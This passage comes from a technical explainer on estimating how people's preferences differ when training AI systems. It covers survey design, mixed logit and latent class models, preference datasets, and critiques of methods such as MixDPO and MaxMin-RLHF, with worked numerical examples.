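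Utility balance is harder to achieve when people disagree. The information that one answer gives about someone's weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing the first option. For A against B, p(1 − p) is 0.197 for a majority member and 0.045 for a minority member, so the question is more than four times as informative about the majority. A pair in which one option has a quarter of a unit more candour and the other has a full unit more reassurance is more informative about the minority. The minority splits evenly, giving 0.25, while the majority chooses the franker option only 14.8% of the time, giving 0.126. A survey of people who disagree should therefore include pairs with several rates of exchange between attributes, because a survey designed around the average respondent may reveal least about the people furthest from the average.

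Software can search for a *D-efficient* design, a set of questions that leaves as little joint uncertainty about all the weights as possible. This search needs a guess at the weights, because p depends on them. The nursing researchers had no earlier estimates and assumed every weight was zero, which makes every question look perfectly balanced. A pilot survey could supply better guesses, ideally including some based on the answers of people who disagree with the majority.

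Each person also has to answer more than one question, and the records have to show which answers came from the same person. In the draft example, 47.4% of people choose A over B when everyone chooses once, but a population in which everyone has the same weights could produce the same share. If everyone chooses twice, 22% of the population with identical weights will choose A both times (0.474²), compared with 32% of the population with the example's majority and minority (0.7 × 0.269² + 0.3 × 0.953²). Without linked records, this difference can't be detected, because the overall share choosing A is 47.4% in both populations.

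Participants in choice experiments usually answer around a dozen questions each. In the experiments covered by *Patient preferences for epilepsy treatment*, a systematic review, they answered between 8 and 18. *Young Adult Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Medication Counseling in China* used eight questions and repeated one to check consistency, which also gives some direct evidence about noise in people's answers.

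It is also hard to get enough variation among chatbot answers. Answers to a prompt are usually sampled independently from one or more language models, and they tend to resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on their prompts and found that a set of four sampled answers included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, and one with survival values 30% of the time. When they instead asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", these shares rose to 60% and 53%.

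They then tested whether the change helped training. A GPT-4o judge chose whichever answer better fitted a given value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. With independently sampled answers, the trained models expressed the value better than the original models only slightly more often than chance. With the more varied answers, they did so about 70–90% of the time. This shows that the varied answers contain the needed signal, but because a language model made the choices, it does not show that anyone has recovered real people's weights from them. Asking for variety also does not guarantee orthogonality, since the traditional answer might also be the longest every time.

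### Priorities that no single case reveals

All these designs assume that a researcher can piece together what people want one case at a time. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question this assumption. They study *decision rules*, which choose an output for every possible case, and describe a person by several *priorities*. Each priority j gives every complete rule F a utility u_j(F) and has a weight ω_j, and the weights add up to one. To choose between outputs y and y′ in case x, the person considers what some rule F does in all the other cases and compares the two complete rules that result:

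$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x\to y}) - u_j(F_{x\to y'})$$

Here F_{x→y} is the rule F with its output in case x changed to y. If the gap is the same whatever F outputs in other cases, the priority is *separable*. Flanigan and Si prove that standard choice models, including the logit, correspond exactly to people who have only separable priorities and can always decide. When the gap depends on F, the person has to combine the gaps for all the rules, for instance by averaging them.

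A priority can be lost in this step. Suppose a rule must give out two identical goods, one at a time, to either a or b. Someone puts 90% of the weight on equality and 10% on favouring a, who is a relative. Equality favours giving the first good to a if b gets the second, and to b if a gets the second. These two effects are equal and opposite, so they cancel, and the person chooses a for each good because of the small family priority. A system that learns from those choices will put all the weight on family and give both goods to a. By the person's own weights, that rule is worth 0.10 and an even split is worth 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of single-case comparisons can recover the weight of a priority that cancels like this.

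Proportionality affects a person's choices, but in a misleading way. Suppose a person wants *a* to receive 60% of the goods and *b* 40%, and measures failure by adding up the squared distances from those shares. With two goods, failure is 0.72 if *b* gets both, 0.32 if *a* gets both and 0.02 if they get one each. Giving a good to *a* therefore reduces failure by 0.70 when *b* gets the other one, while giving it to *b* reduces failure by only 0.30 when *a* gets the other one. On average these differences favour *a*, so the person chooses *a* both times, and a system that treats the cases separately gives both goods to *a*.

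Comments on drafts could raise the same problem. If a teacher wants every pupil to get some encouragement over a term, that aim alone gives no reason to prefer A or B for any one draft. Describing the rest of the rule would often help. If the teacher knows that a pupil has had only criticism so far, the aim clearly favours B. Flanigan and Si suggest first asking people to state their priorities in words and then interpreting their choices in that light, but have not yet tested this.

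They also argue that forced choices hide conflict within a person. Their model adds up the evidence for each option separately. If the total across both options is small, the person is indifferent. If the total is large but the difference between the options is less than some fraction τ of it, the person is in conflict. For example, when the weights are rescaled to add up to one, a majority member choosing between A and B has 1/3 in favour of A and 2/3 in favour of B, a difference of 0.33. A minority member has 0.8 on one side and 0.2 on the other, a difference of 0.6. If τ is 0.4, only the majority member is in conflict.

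Such conflict seems common in hard moral cases. Flanigan and Si coded interviews in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen of them showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was difficult, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices.

They also simulated undecided people who had to choose anyway. Each simulated person weighed five features, and the learning system picked questions that were likely to be informative. When undecided, people tossed a coin, followed their most important feature, or favoured the option most like themselves. The errors in the estimated weights reached 14–24% of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions lost between 0.5% and 2.6% of the utility at stake on average, but the worst single decisions lost between 17% and 39%.

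Letting people report indecision produced much better estimates. With both thresholds (for indifference and for conflict) at 0.4, the error in the weights (the sum of the absolute differences) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. After 100 forced choices it was 0.16, even though these simulated people followed the logit model exactly. Discarding the undecided answers was worse still, with an error of 0.34. It made almost no difference whether people specified conflict or indifference, or said only that they couldn't decide.

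The draft example suggests why the reports help so much. Without noise, a forced choice of B over A shows only that candour has less than half of the total weight. If the person can also report a conflict, doing so puts candour's share between 0.3 and 0.7, and choosing B puts it at 0.3 or less.

These gains depend on people reporting indecision honestly. Flanigan and Si note that real people might use the extra option to avoid the effort of deciding, a long-standing worry in choice experiments. *Applying discrete choice modelling in a priority setting*, a study of preferences for primary care, piloted a "neither" option, concluded that it would draw many neutral answers, and forced people to choose instead. The simulated advantage also disappeared when people were undecided about nearly everything, and it may be smaller when a survey asks everyone the same fixed questions. An "I can't decide"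 button still seems worth piloting.

### What the main datasets can support

*PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalised training, notes that few datasets have the features needed to learn individual preferences. Three public datasets come up most often in work on differing values. Anthropic collected the oldest, usually called HH, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The others are PRISM and Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built using their more varied answers. Most of the figures here come from Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the three.

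| | Anthropic HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Answers linked by person | no | yes | yes |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Attribute ratings | none | general importance, plus ratings of the favourite answer only | none, but written reasons for 44% of comparisons |

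HH can be used to fit a pooled model but little else. About 20 workers supplied roughly 80% of the data, and their individual choices are not identified. Bai and colleagues also let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so some of the disagreement may come from workers understanding those words differently.

A kind of mixed logit can still be fitted to HH. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) fitted one to all three datasets by giving every answer a single quality score and letting only the strength of people's response to it vary. Their method doesn't require knowing who made each comparison because it draws a new strength for each one. But as they acknowledge, it models how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality consists of.

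PRISM is better suited to latent class and hierarchical Bayesian models, as well as to a mixed logit with separate weights, provided the number of attributes is small. With about 19 comparisons each, most people supply too little data to estimate many individual weights. The comparisons also vary in usefulness, because up to four different models answer a participant's opening message, while the two answers to each later message both come from the participant's favourite model and are more alike. Participants wrote their own prompts, so differences in weights can be confused with differences in topic. They rated attributes only for their favourite answer, so researchers need another source of scores to compare two answers on an attribute such as candour.

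Community Alignment can support all three kinds of model, and it has more data per person and more varied answers. Its shared prompts let researchers compare people who saw the same answers, although participants wrote every message after the first themselves. It has no attribute ratings, and the written reasons can only partly replace them, because a participant who calls one answer "honest" hasn't said how honest they found the others.

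None of the three datasets contains each person's ratings of all the answers they compared. A candour weight estimated from any of them therefore combines how much someone cares about candour with what they count as candour.

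## Mixed logit: a continuous spread of weights

A mixed logit allows weights to differ from person to person. It treats each person's weights as a random draw from a population distribution. To describe that distribution, the analyst estimates the average weight on each attribute, how much people vary around that average, and whether people with a high weight on one attribute tend to have a high or low weight on another. The analyst doesn't need to know beforehand who cares most about candour.

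Take someone who answers T questions. For question t, let x_t be the scores of the answer they chose minus the scores of the one they rejected. A person with weights w makes that choice with probability σ(w·x_t), as in the ordinary logit. The weights stay the same from question to question while the noise is fresh each time, so the probability of the whole series is the product of the separate probabilities. Nobody can observe w, so the model averages the product over the population distribution f. With θ standing for the distribution's means, spreads and correlations, this gives

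$$P(\text{all } T \text{ choices}) = \int \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sigma(w\cdot x_t)\Big]\, f(w\mid\theta)\,dw$$

Suppose there are only three equally likely sets of weights, for which A's utility minus B's is −1, 0 and 3:

| | A minus B | Chance of choosing A | Chance of choosing A twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | −1 | 26.9% | 7.2% |
| Second draw | 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Third draw | 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% |
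| Average | 0.67 | 57.4% | 41.0% |

Someone with the average utility difference of 0.67 would choose A 66.1% of the time, but the average chance of choosing A is only 57.4%. The logistic curve flattens at its ends, so the strong preference in the third draw adds little to the average chance. Fitting a plain logit to the 57.4% would give a utility difference of 0.30, less than half the true average.

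The last column shows why the analyst has to multiply each person's probabilities before averaging across people. If one person answers the same question twice, the chance of two As is 41.0%. Wrongly treating the answers as coming from two different people means averaging first and then squaring, which gives 57.4% × 57.4% = 32.9%. The British Department for Transport's *Mixed Logit Models* (2014) warns about this order of operations and notes that a plain logit, which treats repeated answers as independent, makes estimates look more precise than they are.

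### Fitting the model by simulation

The integral usually has no exact formula, so software approximates it with random draws. This method, *maximum simulated likelihood*, has six steps:

1. Choose a family of distributions, such as the normal, and make a first guess at θ. The weights from a plain logit are a sensible guess for the means.
2. For each person, draw many sets of weights from the guessed distribution.
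3. For each set, calculate the logit probability of every choice the person made, and multiply these probabilities together.
4. Average the products over the draws. The result is the simulated probability of that person's choices.
5. Take the logarithm and add up the results for all the people.
6. Adjust θ and repeat, until the total stops rising.

If the weights are normally distributed, the software calculates each one as the mean plus the standard deviation times a random number. It keeps the same random numbers throughout and changes only the mean and standard deviation, so the total changes smoothly with θ.

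Simulation made the model practical. According to *Mixed Logit* (Train, 2012), the first applications were apparently two 1980 studies of demand for cars. They used market shares instead of individual choices, so the researchers had to calculate the integral only once for the whole market. With individual data, the computer has to calculate it for every person each time θ changes.

The Department for Transport suggests at least 200 draws from a Halton sequence, which covers the distribution more evenly than ordinary random numbers. Fitting the model with 200 draws takes somewhat more than 200 times as long as fitting a plain logit. The search can also stop at a local optimum, so the guidance tells analysts to try several starting points. It also tells them to check that the results hold with more draws and to report a plain logit for comparison.

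There is a cheap way to check whether the weights vary at all. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, propose fitting a plain logit, adding an artificial variable for each attribute, and fitting the logit again. The variable is the squared distance between an option's score and the average score in that question, with each option counted according to its predicted chance of being chosen. For two options whose scores differ by d, the variable changes the utility difference by an amount proportional to

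$$(1-2P)\,d^2$$

where P is the predicted chance of choosing the first option. If the coefficient is positive, this term pulls predictions back towards 50%, most of all when the options are far apart. Variation in weights has the same kind of effect, as when it lowered 66.1% to 57.4% above. A coefficient clearly different from zero is therefore a sign that the weights vary. Hensher and Greene (2002), in *The Mixed Logit Model*, report that the test is good at detecting variation but less good at showing which parts of the model should vary.

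### Normal or lognormal weights

The usual starting point is the normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit and so always implies that some people have a weight with the "wrong" sign. CRAN's *The random parameters (or mixed) logit model*, a tutorial for the statistical software R, fits normal weights to choices between hypothetical train trips. The weight on saving time has a mean of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.89, which implies that about 11% of travellers would rather have a slower train. A few people may enjoy long journeys, but the 11% is more likely a result of the normal distribution's shape, since a curve wide enough to fit the weights above zero also extends below it.

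A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the weight is normal, allows only positive weights. In exchange, it has a long upper tail. Hensher and Greene compared four distributions using the choices of 274 New Zealand drivers, who each answered 16 questions about long car journeys. From each fitted model they calculated how much drivers would pay to save an hour:

| Distribution of the time weight | Mean, dollars per hour | Standard deviation | Share with a negative value |
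|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.67 | 5.36 | 19% |
| Triangular | 4.63 | 5.11 | 39% |
| Uniform | 4.63 | 4.59 | 38% |
| Lognormal | 14.76 | 165.40 | 0% |

Every row uses the same drivers and the same answers. The lognormal removes the negative values but triples the mean, because its tail contains a few hypothetical drivers who would pay enormous sums. Average utility has the same problem. If a developer fits a lognormal distribution to the weight on candour and ranks answers by average utility, extreme weights that nobody's choices support could decide the ranking.

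Hensher and Greene suggest a compromise, a triangular distribution whose spread equals its mean. Weights then run from zero to twice the mean, with a peak at the mean. This still rules out negative weights. Fixing the sign makes more sense for price than for reassurance in comments on drafts, where it may be a mistake because some writers find reassurance patronising and would rather have less of it.

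### Correlated or independent weights

Many analysts let each weight vary independently by default. In the draft example, this would hide the fact that people who care more about candour care less about reassurance. The standard deviation is 1.37 for the candour weight and 0.46 for the reassurance weight. With these figures, assuming independence gives a standard deviation of 1.45 for the utility difference between A and B. The true figure is 1.83, so the independent model understates disagreement about the trade-off. The model also gives 1.45 for the value of adding one unit each of candour and reassurance to a reply. The true figure there is 0.92, so the model overstates disagreement about an improvement that everyone wants.

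Allowing every correlation adds many parameters when there are many attributes. Two attributes have one correlation, ten have 45, and the 19 values in Schwartz's theory would have 171. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, say that widely available software can estimate them all, even in models with hundreds of parameters, but that restricting them can also be a reasonable choice. They cite tests on ten datasets in which full correlation fit best in some, a restricted form in others, and no correlation in the rest, so an analyst has to test a restriction on the data at hand. Tests on the same data can also disagree. In the CRAN tutorial's train data, two standard tests reject the hypothesis that the weights are uncorrelated and a third does not.

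A positive correlation between all the weights may mean only that some people choose more consistently than others. The mixed logit includes this variation in scale but cannot separate it from other causes of the correlation.

### Observed traits as predictors

The distribution can also depend on things the analyst knows. For a trait z, a normal candour weight becomes

$$w_{\text{candour}} = b_0 + b_1 z + s\,\varepsilon$$

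where ε is a standard normal draw, b₁ shows how the average weight changes with the trait, and s measures the variation that the trait leaves unexplained. Hensher and Greene let the value of time depend on the length of the trip. Their normal model implies that an hour saved is worth about 6.30 dollars on a one-hour journey and 2.35 dollars on a five-hour one.

Suppose that half the people in the example about comments on drafts are experienced writers, and that 50% of them belong to the frankness-loving minority, compared with 10% of everyone else. The average candour weight is then 2.5 among experienced writers and 1.3 among the others, so b₁ is 1.2. But being an experienced writer explains only 19% of the variance in candour weights. Half of the experienced writers still have the majority's weights, so a system that gave all experienced writers blunt comments would misjudge half of them.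 Traits can sharpen the distribution and help predict the preferences of someone who has answered no questions, but they are a poor replacement for the random part of the model.

### What the approximation theorem promises

Researchers often justify using a mixed logit by citing a theorem by McFadden and Train. If people choose whatever gives them the highest utility, utility varies continuously with the attributes and with people's characteristics, and exact ties have zero probability, then for any margin of error, however small, some mixed logit matches the true choice probabilities to within that margin. The result extends to series of choices and covers almost any pattern of tastes, including the draft example, which is a mixed logit whose distribution has two points.

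The theorem establishes that a suitable mixed logit exists, but McFadden and Train point out that it gives no guidance on which family of distributions to use or how many terms to include, and that the data may not be enough to identify the model. The proof also builds new variables from the original attributes, such as squares and products, and Hess and Train note that the result holds only if the model allows the weights to be correlated. The result is therefore not guaranteed for the model people usually fit, which has a few attributes and an independent normal weight on each.

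In *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, Chang, Narita and Saito (2022) showed that a list of attributes is enough for a fixed set of options exactly when no option's scores equal a combination of the other options' scores with coefficients that add up to one. This usually requires the number of attributes to be at least the number of options minus one, so ten attributes are enough for at most eleven options, and a chatbot can write far more answers than that to any prompt.

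Answers A, B and C fail the condition because C's scores are half of A's plus half of B's. If all three are on offer, no distribution of the two weights can make people choose C more than a third of the time. Giving C the same bonus for everyone would remove that limit, but it couldn't make C the favourite of some people and the last choice of others. Adding an attribute for combining candour with reassurance, with a weight that can vary from person to person, would solve the problem.

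The 2026 version of *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* measures the effect of this limitation using data on DVD sales. With four products and two attributes, a mixed logit that adds up weighted attributes could not closely approximate half of the 24 possible preference rankings. The paper describes a retailer who must stop selling one of two products. The model may predict that customers of one product will switch to the retailer's other products, when those customers, a quarter of the market, would leave without buying anything. The retailer then drops the wrong product. Similarly, a developer who removes a style of answer could misjudge how users will react.

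### When one peak stands for two groups

Suppose a very large number of people from the draft example each choose between A and B twice, and an analyst fits a mixed logit with normal weights. Since the difference between two normal weights is also normal, the model describes the population by a bell curve of utility differences between A and B. A curve with a mean of −0.17 and a standard deviation of 2.0 reproduces the choices almost exactly, but it describes a different population:

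| | Actual population | Fitted normal |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A the first time | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Choose A both times | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Value A above B | 30% | 47% |
| Nearly indifferent (difference below 0.5 either way) | 0% | 20% |
| Average utility difference, A minus B | +0.20 | −0.17 |

The curve is highest near zero, where nobody's weight lies. It shows a population almost evenly divided, with one person in five barely caring, when in fact a minority has strong feelings and a majority has mild ones. Its average also has the wrong sign, so a developer ranking answers by average utility would still put B first, as with the pooled model.

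A third answer from each person would begin to reveal the error. In the actual population, 27.3% choose A three times in a row, while this curve predicts 24.9%. A survey of a few hundred people could easily miss a gap that small, so a good fit to a short series of choices is weak evidence about the shape of the distribution. An analyst who suspects separate groups should also try a distribution with more than one peak.

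### MixDPO: random strength, shared direction

MixDPO, from Imai and colleagues, brings part of the mixed logit into the training of language models. It modifies *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO takes as an answer's reward the change in its log probability since training began:

$$r(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

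Here π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. Let Δr be the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO minimises the first of these losses, averaged over all comparisons, and MixDPO minimises the second:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r) \qquad\qquad -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)\big]$$

DPO uses a fixed β, set to 0.1 in these experiments. MixDPO instead treats β as a positive random variable that represents how sharply someone distinguishes between the two answers, and training adjusts its distribution along with the language model.

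Imai and colleagues tried two distributions, the lognormal and the gamma. For the lognormal, they average over 16 draws at each update. The logarithm of this average tends to fall slightly below the logarithm of the true average, so the resulting gradients are slightly biased, although they describe them as unbiased. For the gamma, the average has an exact formula, an infinite series that they cut off after 1,000 terms. Training took 1.02 times as long as DPO with the lognormal and 1.1 times as long with the gamma.

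The new loss changes which comparisons influence training most. In DPO, the gradient with respect to Δr is 1.8 times as large for a choice to which the model assigns a 12% probability (Δr = −20) as for one to which it assigns 50%. With MixDPO's initial gamma distribution, the ratio at Δr = −20 is only 0.8. At Δr = −50, the ratios are 2.0 for DPO and 0.5 for MixDPO. Imai and colleagues say that the method gives less weight to ambiguous or weakly expressed preferences. But the loss discounts choices that strongly contradict the shared reward whether they are careless clicks or come from people with different values.

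They trained two small open models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on Anthropic HH, PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. For 425 prompts from each dataset, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's reply with one from the same model before preference training. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model. The paper gives two sets of results for the same settings, and the table lists the main text's results first and the appendix's second.

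| | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1 / 58.7 | 59.6 / 61.0 | 62.3 / 64.0 |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0 / 65.9 | 67.6 / 65.7 | 67.9 / 68.3 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9 / 38.0 | 41.2 / 43.3 | 47.6 / 47.0 |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7 / 60.6 | 70.8 / 69.0 | 67.5 / 60.6 |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia | 69.3 / 69.6 | 71.7 / 65.3 | 58.2 / 58.1 |
| Anthropic HH, Llama | 71.6 / 75.3 | 73.8 / 76.8 | 54.9 / 61.4 |

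The headline gain of 11.2 points is for the gamma version on PRISM with Pythia. In the appendix, the same comparison gives 5.3 points, mainly because DPO scored higher there. The gamma version loses badly to DPO on HH. On Community Alignment with Pythia, every method scored below 50%, so the judge preferred the model as it was before preference training, and MixDPO's gain there means it did less harm. The lognormal version looks safer, but its lead over DPO is often small enough to be due to chance.

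It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from learning the distribution. In the appendix, a lognormal with fixed parameters scored 63.5% on PRISM with Pythia, while the learned version scored 61.0%. Learning did help on some other combinations of data and model.

Imai and colleagues compared subgroups by *preference margin*, the log probability of the answer a person chose minus that of the one they rejected. Under ordinary DPO, education groups with few comparisons tended to have below-average margins. On PRISM with Pythia, both versions of MixDPO had average margins at least as high as DPO's in every age, gender, education and employment group, and for all three types of conversation. This is encouraging, but a margin can also grow because the model has become more confident, even if it ranks no more pairs correctly. MixDPO's starting distributions have a mean of about 0.12, compared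 with DPO's 0.1, so at the start of training MixDPO pushes the two answers in an undecided pair apart about 20% harder.

The learned variance of β was generally highest on Community Alignment and lowest on HH. Imai and colleagues interpret this variance as a measure of how much preferences vary within a dataset. But MixDPO draws a new β for every comparison, so a high variance could also come from prompts that vary in difficulty or from careless labelling, rather than from differences between people.

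A deeper limit is that everyone must favour the answer with the higher reward, because β is always positive and each answer has a single reward. People can differ only in how strongly they favour it. Economists have a similar model, in which all of a person's weights rise or fall together. Some researchers argue that this shared scaling accounts for much of the variation in people's weights, according to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*. Hess and Train explain that the model assumes everyone has the same relative weights, so if these do differ, its one measure of spread absorbs some of the difference.

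In the draft example, MixDPO could match the 47.4% of choices that go to A only by giving B the higher reward. Every draw of β would then put the chance of choosing A below 50%. Even if the method linked each person's answers, at most 23.7% of people (half of 47.4%) could choose A twice, while the true figure is 32.3%. No distribution of β can produce that figure, because a minority prefers A and the model includes no one who does.

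Imai and colleagues cite McFadden and Train's theorem, but it doesn't apply to a model with one positive random number. They leave attributes and individual characteristics to future work. A language-model version of the full mixed logit would need several rewards for each answer, such as one for candour and one for reassurance, with a separate random weight on each. It would also need to keep each person's weights fixed across all their choices, which is possible with PRISM and Community Alignment.

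## Latent classes: a few groups with different weights

A latent class model, with its few unobserved groups, keeps apart what a single bell curve blends together. Everyone in a class has the same weights, and the analyst estimates those weights and the class's share of the population. For a person who answers T questions, the mixed logit's integral becomes a sum over C classes:

$$P(\text{all } T \text{ choices}) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} s_c \prod_{t=1}^{T}\sigma(w_c\cdot x_t)$$

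Here s_c is the share of the population in class c, w_c is that class's weights, and x_t is again the scores of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The population in the draft example has two such classes, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3.

### Sorting people by probability

If the analyst knew who belonged to each class, finding the weights would take one ordinary logit fit per class. If the analyst knew the weights, sorting people would be easy too. The *expectation-maximization* (EM) algorithm gets round the problem by alternating between the two tasks:

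1. Guess the weights and share of each class.
2. Calculate each person's probability of belonging to each class, given their choices.
3. Refit each class's weights to everybody's choices, counting each person in proportion to their probability of belonging to that class. Set the class's share to the average of those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 2 uses Bayes' rule. The probability that person i belongs to class c is

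$$\gamma_{ic} = \frac{s_c \prod_t \sigma(w_c\cdot x_{it})}{\sum_{k} s_k \prod_t \sigma(w_k\cdot x_{it})}$$

Take the true weights and shares of the draft example. Before making any choice, a person has a 30% probability of belonging to the minority. If they choose A over B once, this rises to

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.953}{0.3\times 0.953+0.7\times 0.269} = 60\%$$

If someone chooses A twice, the probability that they belong to the minority rises to 84%, and a third A raises it to 95%. But if they choose A twice and then B, it drops to 26%, because members of the minority choose B less than 5% of the time.

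The algorithm can begin with a poor guess. Suppose a very large number of people each choose between A and B three times, and the analyst starts with two equal classes, one choosing A 60% of the time and the other 40%. Someone with three As then has a 77% probability of belonging to the franker class, and someone with none has 23%. Refitting with these probabilities pulls the classes apart, which makes the next round of sorting more decisive:

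| | Share of the franker class | Its chance of choosing A | The other class's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| After one round | 48% | 64% | 32% |
| After five rounds | 43% | 83% | 20% |
| Final estimates | 30% | 95.3% | 26.9% |

With only one pair of answers, this recovers each class's utility difference (+3 and −1) but not its separate weights on candour and reassurance. Estimating those weights requires more varied pairs. A round of EM never makes the fit worse, but EM can stop at a local optimum, as can the search that fits a mixed logit. Analysts therefore run it from many random starting points and keep the best fit. If both classes start with identical weights, their weights remain identical in every later round.

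A cruder version, hard assignment, puts each person entirely in whichever class makes their choices most probable. In the example, even if it starts with the true weights, it puts the people with three As in one class and everyone else in the other. The franker class then appears never to choose B, so the logit fit pushes its utility difference towards infinity. The 14% of the minority who chose B at least once end up in the majority's class. Hard assignment makes groups look more different than they are, and average utility calculated from the fit could be badly wrong.

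### How many classes?

Adding a class never lowers the best achievable fit to the data, so the analyst can't choose the number of classes by fit alone. *Information criteria* subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood. With k parameters and n people, the Akaike criterion (AIC) subtracts k and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) subtracts (k/2) ln n. The analyst chooses the model with the highest result. Software usually multiplies the result by −2, in which case the lowest value is best.

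These penalties can cause a model to miss a small group. Suppose that 12 of 400 people (3%) have the minority's weights, and that each person chooses between A and B three times. A second class adds two parameters, its share and its utility difference, and would typically raise the log-likelihood by roughly 4. AIC subtracts 2 for these parameters and BIC subtracts 6, so selection by AIC would usually keep the second class and selection by BIC would usually merge it into the first. The merged model predicts that everyone chooses A 29% of the time, but the minority chooses it 95% of the time. The sample would have to include some 600 or 700 people before selection by BIC kept both classes. With ten attributes, a new class adds eleven parameters, and the penalties rise to 11 and 33.

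Another approach is to fit each model to some of the people and see how well it predicts the choices of the rest. Accuracy is a poor measure for this. In the 3% example, even after a person has chosen A twice, a two-class model gives only a 46% chance of a third A. It therefore predicts B for everyone, as a one-class model does, so the two models are equally accurate. The log-likelihood of the new choices is higher with two classes, by about 0.009 per person, but in a test on 400 people the standard error of that difference would be 0.007.

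Analysts also check whether the same classes reappear when the model is fitted from different random starts or to different subsets of the data. A random half of the 400 people would contain about six members of the minority, and sometimes only two or three. A class that small may appear in some runs but not others, and an analyst who keeps only stable classes will then drop it.

The evidence for a particular number of classes is often weak. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) groups comparisons by the similarity of their text and chooses three "preference modes" after trying two to six. It uses the silhouette score, which compares each item's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the chosen solution reached only 0.199. Running the algorithm from 20 random starts helps it find a good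 grouping into three but doesn't show that three groups exist.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, chose the number of classes using separate validation data from each group they had simulated. Accuracy showed no trend as the number of classes increased, but the gap between the rewards of preferred and rejected answers stopped growing much after four. They therefore used four classes for both datasets, although one contained only three types of person. Checking each group separately keeps small groups from being outweighed by large ones, but it requires knowing in advance which groups to check. When the groups are unknown, a sensible precaution is to fit one or two more classes than the criteria favour and see whether people in an extra class would want different answers from the system.

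### A class may not be a community

A class may not correspond to a group that exists outside the model, even if it is easy to give it a name such as "the frank people". Greene points out in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, a set of lecture slides, that a mixture with enough components can approximate any distribution, whether or not the population contains distinct types. In his example, 70% of the observations come from a source with an average of 5, and 30% come from a source with an average of 3. A mixture of two bell curves fits the data well, but neither component matches a source. The larger component has 71% of the observations and an average of 3.3, and the smaller one has an average of 7.1.

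The same thing can happen when there are no groups. The bell curve that nearly reproduced the draft example in the previous section has a single peak. If people drawn from it each choose between A and B three times, a two-class model matches their choices exactly. In that model, nearly half the population chooses A about four times in five, and the rest choose it less than one time in five. A developer could wrongly conclude from this that the population is split into two camps.

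Real classes may also match poorly with groups that people recognise. In the earlier figures, experienced writers make up five-sixths of the minority that prefers frankness, but half of all experienced writers are outside that minority, so "experienced writers" would be a misleading label for the class. It is safer to describe a class by its weights ("values candour four times as much as reassurance") than by a guess about who is in it.

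### Reward models for classes

Classes appeal to AI developers as a compromise between a separate reward model for every user, which *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) calls impractical, and a single model for everybody, which it calls suboptimal. The paper instead trains one model for each cluster of users. Pooling people within a cluster also helps when each of them has given little feedback. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) found that learning the clusters and their reward models together produced more stable groups than modelling each person and then clustering.

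*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential version of this idea. It first showed, using users simulated by GPT-4, that a pooled reward model can predict a minority's choices poorly. With two groups of equal size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

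Their solution trains one reward model per class, using the hard-assignment version of EM, and then trains a single language model to serve the worst-off class as well as it can. In tests on three datasets, each with 60 simulated training users, the algorithm had assigned every user to the correct class after four rounds. But those users came from two groups of equal size whose preferences were designed to differ. The tests therefore don't show that the method can find a minority outnumbered ten to one, which is the situation it was designed for.

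Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, describe each person as a blend of K learned prototypes instead of a member of one class. For a new user, the model has to estimate only a few mixing proportions, not a whole reward model. An equal blend of two classes differs from an equal chance of belonging to either. In the draft example, blending the two sets of weights equally gives (2.5, 1.5), and a person with those weights chooses A over B 73% of the time. Someone equally likely to belong to either class has a 61% chance of choosing A, which becomes 27% or 95% once we learn their class. Blends suit people with intermediate views, but they can't represent anyone whose weights lie outside the range the prototypes span.

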